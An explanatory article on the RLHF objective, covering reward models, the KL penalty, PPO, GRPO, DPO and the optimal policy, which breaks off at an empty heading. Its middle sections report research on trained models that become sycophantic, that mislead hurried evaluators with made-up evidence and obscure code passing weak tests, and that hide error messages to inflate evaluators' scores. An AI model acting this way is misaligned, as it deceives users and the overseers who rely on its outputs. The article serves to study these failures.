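# The RLHF objective: how preference scores and penalties are combined, what the mixture rewards, and when training yields the intended policy

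## How training from human preferences works and what its objective contains

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. Developers use it when a good response is easier to recognise than to specify. People compare responses, and a second network learns to predict their choices. An algorithm then adjusts the language model to favour responses that the second network scores highly, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini were all trained with some version of this method.

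A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Multiplying the probabilities of each token in a response gives the probability of the whole response. Reinforcement learning researchers call a distribution over actions a policy. Here the actions are responses, and the policy is written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for response $y$, prompt $x$ and adjustable parameters $\theta$. RLHF affects a model's behavior only by changing these probabilities.

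### One pass through the stages

OpenAI's InstructGPT models are the standard example of training from human preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built them from GPT-3, which had been trained only to continue text from the internet.

Supervised fine-tuning comes first. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate these demonstrations on about 13,000 prompts. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model serves as the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, for the rest of the process.

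Next, for each of about 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked four to nine responses from best to worst. The team fitted a reward model to these rankings, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. The gap between two responses' scores is the predicted log-odds that a labeller prefers the higher-scoring one, so a gap of 1 means a predicted preference of 73%. Only the gaps are meaningful, so the team shifted all the scores to give the labellers' own demonstrations an average of zero.

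Reinforcement learning then starts, on about 31,000 unlabelled prompts. The policy generates a response (a rollout), the reward model scores it, and the algorithm adjusts $\theta$. InstructGPT's training ran for 256,000 rollouts. Labellers don't judge the rollouts during this stage, so human preferences affect the policy only through the reward model. Developers can repeat the last two stages with new comparisons, though most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from the supervised models and relatively few from policies further along in training.

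### The composite objective

The quantity that training maximises is a weighted sum. With all the common terms included, it looks like this:

$$
\begin{aligned}
J(\theta) ={} & \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[ r_\phi(x,y) + \sum_k w_k\, s_k(x,y) \Big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big] \\
& + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_{\text{pre}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z)\big] + \eta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[H(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x))\big]
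\end{aligned}
$$

Here $D$ is the set of training prompts, $r_\phi$ is the reward model's score, and $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. All other terms are optional, and omitting one is the same as setting its weight to zero.

- The pretraining term (weight $\gamma$) grows with the probability that the policy gives to ordinary documents $z$ from the original training corpus, which counteracts the loss of general skills.
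- The entropy bonus (weight $\eta$) grows as the policy spreads its probability over more responses, so that training keeps sampling alternatives.

The remaining extras are scores $s_k$ on individual responses, each with its own weight $w_k$, negative for a penalty:

- A length term depends on the number of tokens in the response.
- A format reward checks surface structure, for instance whether the final answer stands where the prompt asked for it.
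- A safety reward scores how harmful the response is, usually with a classifier or a second reward model.
- A correctness reward compares the result with a known answer or runs tests on it.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and the trained policy gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. The divergence is then $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368$. If the reward model scores A at 1 and B at 0, the objective (with no optional terms) has the following values.

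| Policy's probability of A | Expected score | KL from reference | Objective at β = 0.02 | Objective at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.368 | 0.893 | 0.532 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.637 | 0.977 | 0.353 |

Of the three policies, the 0.99 policy has the highest objective value under the light penalty, but the 0.90 policy has the highest under the heavy penalty. Under the heavy penalty, the 0.99 policy has a lower objective value than the starting policy.

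The order of the two distributions matters. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the usual order gives a large penalty when the policy puts substantial probability where the reference policy has little. Going from an even split to 99–1 gives a penalty of 0.64, as in the table, but going from 99–1 to an even split gives 1.61. The penalty is therefore large for taking up a response that the reference policy would almost never give, and fairly small for dropping one that it gives often. Because summing over every possible response to a real prompt is infeasible, implementations compute $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ on each sampled response, and the average of that quantity is the divergence.

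### How scores change probabilities

A policy-gradient method samples responses and then makes each sampled token more or less probable in proportion to its advantage. The advantage is the reward that followed the token minus the reward expected from that point in the text. The update follows $\mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\hat{A}_t\big]$, where $a_t$ is the token, $s_t$ is the text before it and $\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage.

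*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the policy-gradient method used to train InstructGPT. PPO computes the ratio of each token's new probability to its probability under the policy that generated the batch. Once this ratio leaves a band such as 0.8 to 1.2 in the direction that raises the objective, moving it further adds nothing to the objective. This clipping limits each step away from the most recent policy, whereas the KL penalty limits the total distance from the reference policy. PPO usually estimates the expected reward with a separate value network.

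*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops the value network. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score from its score, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one response in four scores 1 and the others score 0, its advantage is +1.73 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.58. If all four score the same, their scores provide no training signal for that prompt.

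*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) removed both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. DPO, as the method is known, relies on an algebraic link between a reward function and the policy that maximises it under a KL penalty, and so turns each comparison directly into a loss on the policy:

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big), \qquad h_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

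where $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ the rejected one and $\sigma$ the logistic function. In its basic form it works from a fixed set of comparisons, so nothing the policy newly generates during training enters the loss.

### From Atari to InstructGPT

The method began with games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and asked which showed better behaviour. Feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions was enough for many of the tasks, and about an hour of feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour for which nobody had an obvious reward formula. Their method had no reference policy and therefore no penalty for diverging from one. New comparisons collected during training kept the agent from exploiting flaws in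 the learned reward.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a language model, the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and adopted the KL penalty from earlier work on dialogue. Five thousand comparisons were enough to change the model's style, and people preferred the tuned model's continuations to the original's 86% of the time. The method worked less well for summarising, where models trained on 60,000 comparisons mostly copied whole sentences from the article.

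A year later, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) supervised their labellers more closely and trained larger models on Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The researchers used the KL term to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep its responses close to those the reward model was trained on.

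InstructGPT kept that reward and added the pretraining term:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_{\text{pre}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z)\big], \qquad \beta = 0.02,\ \gamma = 27.8$$

The two coefficients multiply quantities on different scales, so we cannot tell which term matters more by comparing their sizes. The KL penalty was light, however. If the policy makes a response about 22,000 times more probable than the reference policy does, the log-ratio is 10 and the penalty is 0.2. On the reward model's scale, a difference of 0.2 between two responses corresponds to a predicted preference of 55% to 45%.

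Ouyang and colleagues added the pretraining term because plain RLHF had lowered the model's scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. The term greatly reduced those declines and barely changed labellers' preferences. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's output to that of the same-sized GPT-3 85% of the time.

### What differs in 2025 and 2026

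Much recent training keeps the form of the objective but gets the score from a different source. In mathematics and programming, a rule can often check the outcome, and researchers call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives a typical version, in which the reward is 1 if the answer is equivalent to the known answer and 0 otherwise, and GRPO optimises this reward with a KL penalty. For software, *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes SWE-RL, whose rule compares the model's proposed fix with the true patch. Earlier, *DeepSeekMath* used an intermediate approach, in which the score came from a learned reward model but the labels for that model came from checking answers.

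Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 still use a KL penalty against a reference policy. Training with verifiable rewards sometimes omits the penalty, as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) does for mathematics with tools. Omitting it is easier to justify in that setting because a rule that compares answers has no training data for the policy to stray from, though the penalty also serves other purposes.

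Language models now also do part of the labellers' work. A judge model is a language model that, given instructions or written criteria, grades a response or picks the better of two. Its output can be used directly as the reward or as comparison data for a reward model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used the second method in some of its experiments, where GPT-4.1 Nano labelled 43,008 response pairs for a policy of 3 billion parameters.

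Learned preference scores are also still in use. *Rufus-Air*, an open recipe from September 2026, trains its policy with a public reward model and a linear length penalty. It uses only the prompts from a public preference dataset, not the human choices, so no new human judgment enters its reinforcement learning stage. Its developers preferred this to DPO because the reward then applies to the policy's own rollouts.

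### What "incentive" means

People often say that RLHF gives a model an incentive to flatter or to write at length. In the sense the formula supports, an objective gives an incentive for a kind of response if making that response more probable raises $J$. In the table above, there is an incentive to go from 0.90 to 0.99 when $\beta$ is 0.02 and an incentive against it when $\beta$ is 1. This follows from the scores and penalties alone, without assuming that the model wants anything. Schulman and colleagues use the word in the same sense when they write that clipping removes the incentive to move a probability ratio outside its band. Whether some trained models come to condition their behaviour on beliefs about the grader (reward-seeking) is a separate empirical question.

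An incentive in this sense can also have no effect, because policy-gradient methods learn from the responses they sample. A high-scoring response that the policy practically never produces earns no reward, so training does not directly make it more likely.

### Three questions about convergence

"Does training converge on the intended policy?" sounds like one question and contains three, with answers that can differ within a single training run.

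PPO may not reach the best policy under the written objective. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that PPO is only an approximate optimiser, and that its result depends on sampling, on how it assigns credit to tokens and on how noisy its estimates are. Ziegler and colleagues tested how close PPO comes to the best policy in a setting where a sentiment classifier stood in for the human judge. Because they knew the reward exactly, they could work out the best attainable score at each KL divergence and plot PPO's results against it.

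The written objective may not express what the designers wanted, even if training optimises it perfectly. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) defines the gap as an error term, $e_\phi(x,y) = \hat{r}_\phi(x,y) - r^*(x,y)$, the proxy reward minus the intended one, and notes that preference labels do not normally reveal its size. In the 2019 work, for example, labellers preferred copied summaries to ones written by people, and Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were using copying as a quick test of accuracy. InstructGPT's gap was deliberate. Labellers put helpfulness first when they produced the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because those were what the team really cared about. Better optimisation does not close such gaps, and past some point it can make the results worse (over-optimisation).

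Early evidence from InstructGPT on whether behaviour learned in training carries over to other prompts and situations was fairly encouraging. Labellers who had produced none of the training data preferred its output at about the same rate as those who had. The model also followed instructions about code, and sometimes instructions in other languages, although its training data were over 96% English and contained little of either. But Ouyang and colleagues called the labeller experiment preliminary, and a policy could behave well during training either because it pursues the intended goal or because it pursues the grader's approval. Distinguishing these explanations requires situations where the two goals would lead to different responses.

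## Fitting the reward model, and what preference data reward

InstructGPT's rule for turning score gaps into predicted preferences is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952 and the standard choice for reward models. Written as a probability, it is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_\phi(x,y_1)}}{e^{r_\phi(x,y_1)} + e^{r_\phi(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_1) - r_\phi(x,y_2)\big)$$

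Training looks for the parameters $\phi$ that make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. For one comparison, with $y_w$ preferred and $y_l$ rejected, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big) = \log\!\left(1 + e^{\,r_\phi(x,y_l) - r_\phi(x,y_w)}\right)$$

Suppose the network scores response A at 1.2 and response B at 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a labeller prefers A is 69%. If the labeller picks A, the loss is 0.37 and the update widens the gap a little. If the labeller picks B, the loss is 1.17 and the update narrows the gap about twice as strongly. When many labellers judge the same pair, the updates balance once the predicted probability matches the share who prefer A. If seven in ten prefer A, the gap settles at ln(7/3), or 0.85. If all ten prefer A, no finite gap minimises the loss, so the gap keeps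 growing until training stops or the network can't widen it further.

The gap between two responses' scores therefore reflects how reliably people choose one over the other, not how much better it is. A clumsy opening that nine in ten labellers vote against lowers a response's score by 2.2 points, while a dangerous factual error that only two in three vote against lowers it by 0.7.

### What the comparisons leave open

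InstructGPT's developers could shift all their scores by a constant because the loss depends only on the gaps between scores. The shift can even differ from prompt to prompt, since comparisons fix the scores for each prompt only up to a constant, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia note in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026). Adding 5 to every score for one prompt does no harm to policy training, because the gaps between responses stay the same. But raw scores aren't comparable across prompts, so a 3 on a medical question and a 1 on a poem don't show that the medical answer is better.

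The comparisons also don't determine how to score responses unlike any that people compared. If every response in the data was under 300 words, the reward model must extrapolate to score a 2,000-word response, and nothing in the data can correct that score. This problem is worse in reinforcement learning than in ordinary prediction because the policy changes during training, and the reward model has to score whatever the policy now produces.

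### From a preference for agreement to an incentive to agree

Sycophancy is the best-studied case of a human preference that leads to unwanted model behaviour. A sycophantic model endorses a user's claims, preferences or view of themselves when it should correct them.

Suppose a user states a false belief in a prompt, and the reference policy agrees 40% of the time and corrects the user 60% of the time. Labellers who see one response of each kind pick the agreeing one 60% of the time. If all agreeing responses score alike and all corrections score alike, the fitted gap between the two scores is ln 1.5, or 0.41. A policy that exactly maximises the score minus the KL penalty multiplies the odds of agreeing by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$. It agrees 50% of the time at β = 1 and 97% of the time at β = 0.1. A fairly mild preference and a light penalty can therefore produce a policy that nearly always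 agrees, even though no labeller wanted one.

Shapira and colleagues prove a general version. Let $p$ be the reference policy's probability of agreeing on some prompt. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over its agreeing responses, $m_0$ the same average over its corrections, and $Z$ the average over all its responses. The best policy under the written objective then agrees more often by

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{Z}\,(m_1 - m_0)$$

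If the reference policy almost never agrees with the false claim, $p(1-p)$ is close to zero and there is little agreement to amplify. Because the averages are taken over exponentiated scores, a few agreeing responses with very high scores can determine the outcome when β is small, even if the typical agreeing response scores badly.

When the penalty is heavy and the policy moves only a little, whether training pushes it towards agreement depends on the average log-odds that labellers prefer an agreeing response to a correction, not just on how often they prefer it. If 60% of labellers prefer agreement in nine out of ten pairs, and 99% prefer the correction in the tenth, agreement wins most pairs and most votes. But the average log-odds are slightly negative, so training would push the policy towards correcting.

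Findings on whether real preference data contain the bias have become more qualified over time. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provided the early evidence in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 response pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's published dataset of crowdworkers' choices, and had GPT-4 describe each pair by 23 features, such as which response was more truthful. A regression on those features predicted human choices 71% of the time, about as well as a large preference model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

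The same researchers then tested the preference model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive agreeing answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually won, but lost 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. The test was harsh because the researchers had selected each agreeing answer from 4,096 samples. Some sycophancy was present before Claude 2's reinforcement learning began, and two kinds increased as training optimised against the preference model. However, using the preference model to pick the highest-scoring of several samples from an earlier model reduced two kinds.

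Shapira and colleagues measured the gap separately for each prompt, which was a question with a user's mistaken belief attached. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses per prompt and scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then used best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. Raising N made the selected responses more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement scored higher and less sycophantic on the rest. An average over all prompts would hide the fact that the same reward model can have both effects.

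*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), the most recent check, complicates the simple account that people like agreement and models learn it. The paper separates warranted agreement with the user's claim from unwarranted agreement. It used a language model to grade comparisons from three datasets: HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena (where users vote between two models' answers to their own prompts) and Community Alignment (which samples annotators from five countries). The table gives, in percentage points, the share of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

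| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement occurs in cases where agreeing is right. There is a large exception in Chatbot Arena, where voters favoured the more agreeable answer even when a user's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid. Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable answer in such cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute the difference partly to who judges the answers and what instructions they are given. Shapira and colleagues make a related conjecture that bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person may share the prompt's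 mistake. The three datasets differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to test this conjecture.

These results conflict less than they first seem to, because a small average preference can hide a strong one on a particular kind of prompt, and training with a light KL penalty amplifies whatever preference exists. A reward model may also overgeneralise, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out. Even if most agreeable answers in the data agreed with something true, the model can learn to score agreement itself more highly.

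Replacing people with a judge model doesn't necessarily remove the pressure toward sycophancy. In the same study, the researchers chose values likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers, such as empathy and supportiveness, and wrote grading criteria that either stressed or suppressed each one. After 1,000 steps of GRPO on a 3-billion-parameter model, the policies trained on the stressed versions agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often. The effect is modest, and the researchers had picked the values to produce it. Randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

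One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward when a response agrees with a false claim. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that prevents training from making the policy more sycophantic than the reference policy. In the 60–40 example, this penalty is 0.41, equal to the reward gap. Applying it requires a reliable detector of agreement, and training may also lead the policy to exploit that detector's mistakes.

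### Looking right to a hurried evaluator

An evaluator may want the correct answer and still fail to recognise it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues studied this problem in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using two tasks whose correct answers they knew. They trained two models with PPO, each with 7 billion parameters. One answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote Python programs.

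The question-answering model was trained in two separate runs, one with a general reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes and one with a reward model fitted to people's judgments of arguments on this kind of task. For programs, the reward was 1 if the code passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. This rule was based on a pilot study in which evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

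People then judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per answer, and ten computing students had ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. The outputs were barely more correct after RLHF in any of the three runs, but the judges approved them more often.

| Training reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs judged correct, before → after |
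|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column uses only questions that the models got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a change in which questions they failed can't explain the rise. Lack of effort doesn't explain it either, because readers used their full three minutes both times and the students spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. Most of the problem therefore came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning.

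The trained question-answering model made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the students relied on their own tests, which its faulty programs tended to pass. One faulty program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's full set, compared with 58% for the untrained model's program for the same problem.

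The programming result partly follows from the experiment's design, because the reward deliberately imitated quick checking. The run with the general reward model is more worrying, since fitting a reward model to Chatbot Arena votes is ordinary practice. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the evaluators' time or expertise, so their results don't show how much more of either would be enough. The models were also small and are now old. Stronger ones could be more accurate, more persuasive or both.

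### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Giving evaluators more time doesn't help if they can't see the relevant facts. A person judging a software agent may see its log and final message but not every command it ran. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what RLHF learns in this situation by comparing the true value of what the agent did, $G$, with the value the evaluator would expect from the observations alone, $G_{\text{obs}}$. If the observations follow deterministically from what happened, then with unlimited comparisons the reward model learns $G_{\text{obs}}$.

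In the first example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then a toolkit called CUDA. It can append a command that hides error messages. An evaluator who sees no mention of CUDA in the log doesn't know whether the agent skipped the step or hid a failure. Suppose, for illustration, that a visible failure is worth −5, a skipped step 0 and a hidden failure −6. An evaluator who thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure then scores the log at −0.6. Hiding the error makes the true outcome worse by 1 but raises the score by 4.4. With these values, hiding a failure scores better than showing it as long as the evaluator thinks the chance of a hidden failure is below about 83%.

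Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. For any course of events, the overestimation error is $\max(0, G_{\text{obs}} - G)$ and the underestimation error is $\max(0, G - G_{\text{obs}})$. A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to another policy if it has both a higher average overestimation error and a higher observed score. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive.

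The second example shows the opposite failure. The agent installs NumPy, a Python library, and by default a successful installation leaves nothing in the log. The evaluator would rather not read a long log, but if they suspect that no output means the agent skipped the step, they give a verbose installation the better score. The agent then learns to produce output nobody wants to prove that it did the work. This is overjustification, in which a policy has a lower average underestimation error than another policy but achieves less true value.

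The paper compares a policy that is best by the evaluators' estimates but not in fact with one that is best in fact but not by the estimates. It proves that, when observations are deterministic, the first policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the second. The result extends to DPO because the problem lies in the comparisons, which DPO also uses.

A developer who knew exactly what evaluators see and believe could correct for some of this. In small simulations, this correction led to the best policy in three of four cases where ordinary RLHF had missed it. But the correction can't recover information that the observations never contained. For example, a successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages, so no number of comparisons can distinguish the two cases. The theorem also assumes that evaluators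 are otherwise sensible and have a single fixed set of values, so real evaluators may well do worse.

### One score for people who disagree

Even if evaluators see everything and judge carefully, they may want different things, and a single reward model fits one set of scores to all of them. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how bad the result can be for the average user. They assume that each user values each response between 0 and 1 and chooses by their own Bradley-Terry model with sharpness $k$. At $k = 5$, a user who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time.

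Distortion is the worst-case ratio between the highest average value that any permitted policy could give users and the average value that the trained policy gives them. A distortion of 1 would be perfect. Gölz and colleagues work in the limit of unlimited comparisons, so the distortion they study isn't caused by a shortage of data.

Some loss is unavoidable. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion better than

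$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

which is about 2.5 at $k = 5$. The data don't reveal enough about how strongly each person feels. RLHF does worse than this bound. Without a KL limit, its distortion grows at least in proportion to $k$ and at most with its square. With a KL limit, it can grow exponentially in $k$, and if the two responses in a comparison aren't drawn independently, there may be no bound at all. DPO has the same distortion in their analysis.

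The proof uses three responses, A, B and C. As a numerical example, let $k = 5$. For 96% of users, A is worth 0.2, B is worth 0 and C is worth 1. For the other 4%, B is worth 1 and the others are worth 0. C is drawn a hundred times as often as A or B, so nearly all comparisons involve C. Against C, B wins 4.6% of the time, because of the 4% who value it, and A wins 3.7%. The reward model therefore scores B above A, although 70% of users would choose A over B. This ranking fits the common comparisons with C but gets the rare comparison of A with B wrong.

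This wouldn't matter if the policy could produce C. But suppose the reference policy almost never produces C, so the KL limit leaves a choice between A and B. RLHF then shifts the policy towards B, even though B is worth 0.04 to the average user and A is worth 0.19.

This is a worst case built to make the method fail, so we can infer little from it about typical losses. It requires that people compared responses different from those the reference policy gives. Gölz and colleagues don't establish what happens when the compared responses match the policy's. The concern is probably greater for teams that reuse a public dataset than for those that collect comparisons from their own model.

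Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy that does at least as well as any permitted rival in head-to-head preferences, instead of relying on a single score. Its distortion matches the lower bound that no method can beat, with or without a KL limit. This makes it worth serious consideration where users disagree sharply, although the guarantee still allows a large loss when $k$ is high.

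### What to check before training on the score

The usual first check on a reward model is held-out accuracy, the share of unseen comparisons in which it scores the preferred response higher. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) gives 60–75% as the usual maximum in practice. This is better than it sounds, because labellers often disagree. If they split 70–30 on every pair, no reward model can get more than 70% right.

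Public benchmarks use cleaner comparisons. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly tests whether a reward model can pick the one acceptable response out of four, so guessing gets 25%. The best model tested averaged 84% over six areas but only 66% on following precise instructions, such as answering without a given letter. An average can therefore hide a weakness in the area a developer cares about.

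Held-out accuracy can't reveal a bias that the labellers share. If they favour flattering answers, a reward model that has learned to favour flattery will measure as more accurate. So developers also need to compare the scores of equally good answers that differ in only one feature that shouldn't matter, such as tone, formatting or length (the best-known source of bias). In a harder test, they give the attractive feature to the worse answer and count how often the better one still scores higher. To test for sycophancy, they can keep the question fixed and reverse the user's stated opinion.

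Malik and colleagues test reward models on questions with several right answers. For example, "red" and "green" are equally good answers to "Name a colour of the rainbow." A reward model passes if every right answer outscores every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. Without the second condition, training could push the policy more strongly towards always saying "red" than towards answering correctly.

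Even a reward model that passes all these tests may produce a poor policy. Lambert and Calandra call the general problem objective mismatch. Developers fit the reward model to agree with labellers, train the policy to raise the score, and then evaluate the result with different measures. Success at one step doesn't guarantee success at the next, though people often assume that a rising score means an improving model. Their position paper had no new experiments, but later measurements support it. *R-Align* (2026) compared the accuracy of generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, with the results of the policies trained on them. The correlations on three benchmarks were between 0.22 and 0.38. On at least one of these benchmarks, the accuracies all fell between 73% and 76%, which leaves little variation to correlate with policy results. A measure that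 also took the reasoning into account had a correlation of 0.95 on that benchmark.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives part of the explanation. RLHF applies the reward model only to the policy's own responses, so accuracy on other models' responses can mislead. For example, Malik and colleagues found that results could fall significantly when the reward model and the policy came from different model families, whatever the benchmark score. They advise against simply choosing the reward model at the top of a leaderboard.

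Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of errors. A reward model might rank 99 pairs in 100 correctly but score one kind of bad response far too high. This mistake barely lowers its accuracy, but a policy that produces such responses during training will learn to produce more of them. How widely the scores spread over the policy's responses also affects how quickly the policy can learn.

Developers can catch some of this with an inexpensive check before any reinforcement learning. They draw many responses per prompt from the reference policy, keep the highest-scoring one, and ask evaluators with enough time and full access to the facts whether it is better than an ordinary sample. If the selected responses are longer, more flattering or more confidently wrong, training on the score will probably push the policy the same way. This check can only find faults in responses that the reference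 policy already gives, so developers still need new comparisons once the policy starts producing different responses.

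## Choosing the KL penalty and working out the best policy

After fitting a reward model, developers must choose β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The same scores can produce a better model or a much worse one depending on β. For the basic objective, reward minus KL penalty, a short formula gives the policy that maximises the objective, so developers can see why β has this effect without training anything.

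### Deriving the target distribution

Take one prompt, and let $r(y)$ be the total score of response $y$, including any weighted extra scores. The objective for that prompt is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The probabilities have to sum to 1. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, handles this in the standard way, by adding the term $\lambda\big(1 - \sum_y \pi(y)\big)$ and setting the derivative with respect to each probability to zero:

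$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) - \lambda = 0$$

Solving for the log-ratio and exponentiating gives

$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\; e^{r(y)/\beta}\; e^{-(\lambda+\beta)/\beta}$$

The last factor is the same for every response, so it only rescales the probabilities to make them sum to 1. Writing it as $1/Z(x)$ gives the target distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

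The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(score/β). This policy is the only optimal one because the objective is strictly concave.

The proof in *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) takes a different route to the same result. Substituting $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z$ into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

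The first term doesn't depend on the policy, so maximising the objective means minimising the policy's divergence from the target. The penalty instead measures divergence from the reference policy. The identity also implies that a policy's objective value falls below the maximum by β times its divergence from the target.

Adding an entropy bonus with weight $\eta$ changes the best policy to one proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta/(\beta+\eta)}\, e^{r/(\beta+\eta)}$, so the bonus weakens the influence of both the reference policy and the score. The KL penalty already includes an entropy bonus, because $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ equals the policy's entropy plus the average of $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ under the policy.

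### Four responses at three penalties

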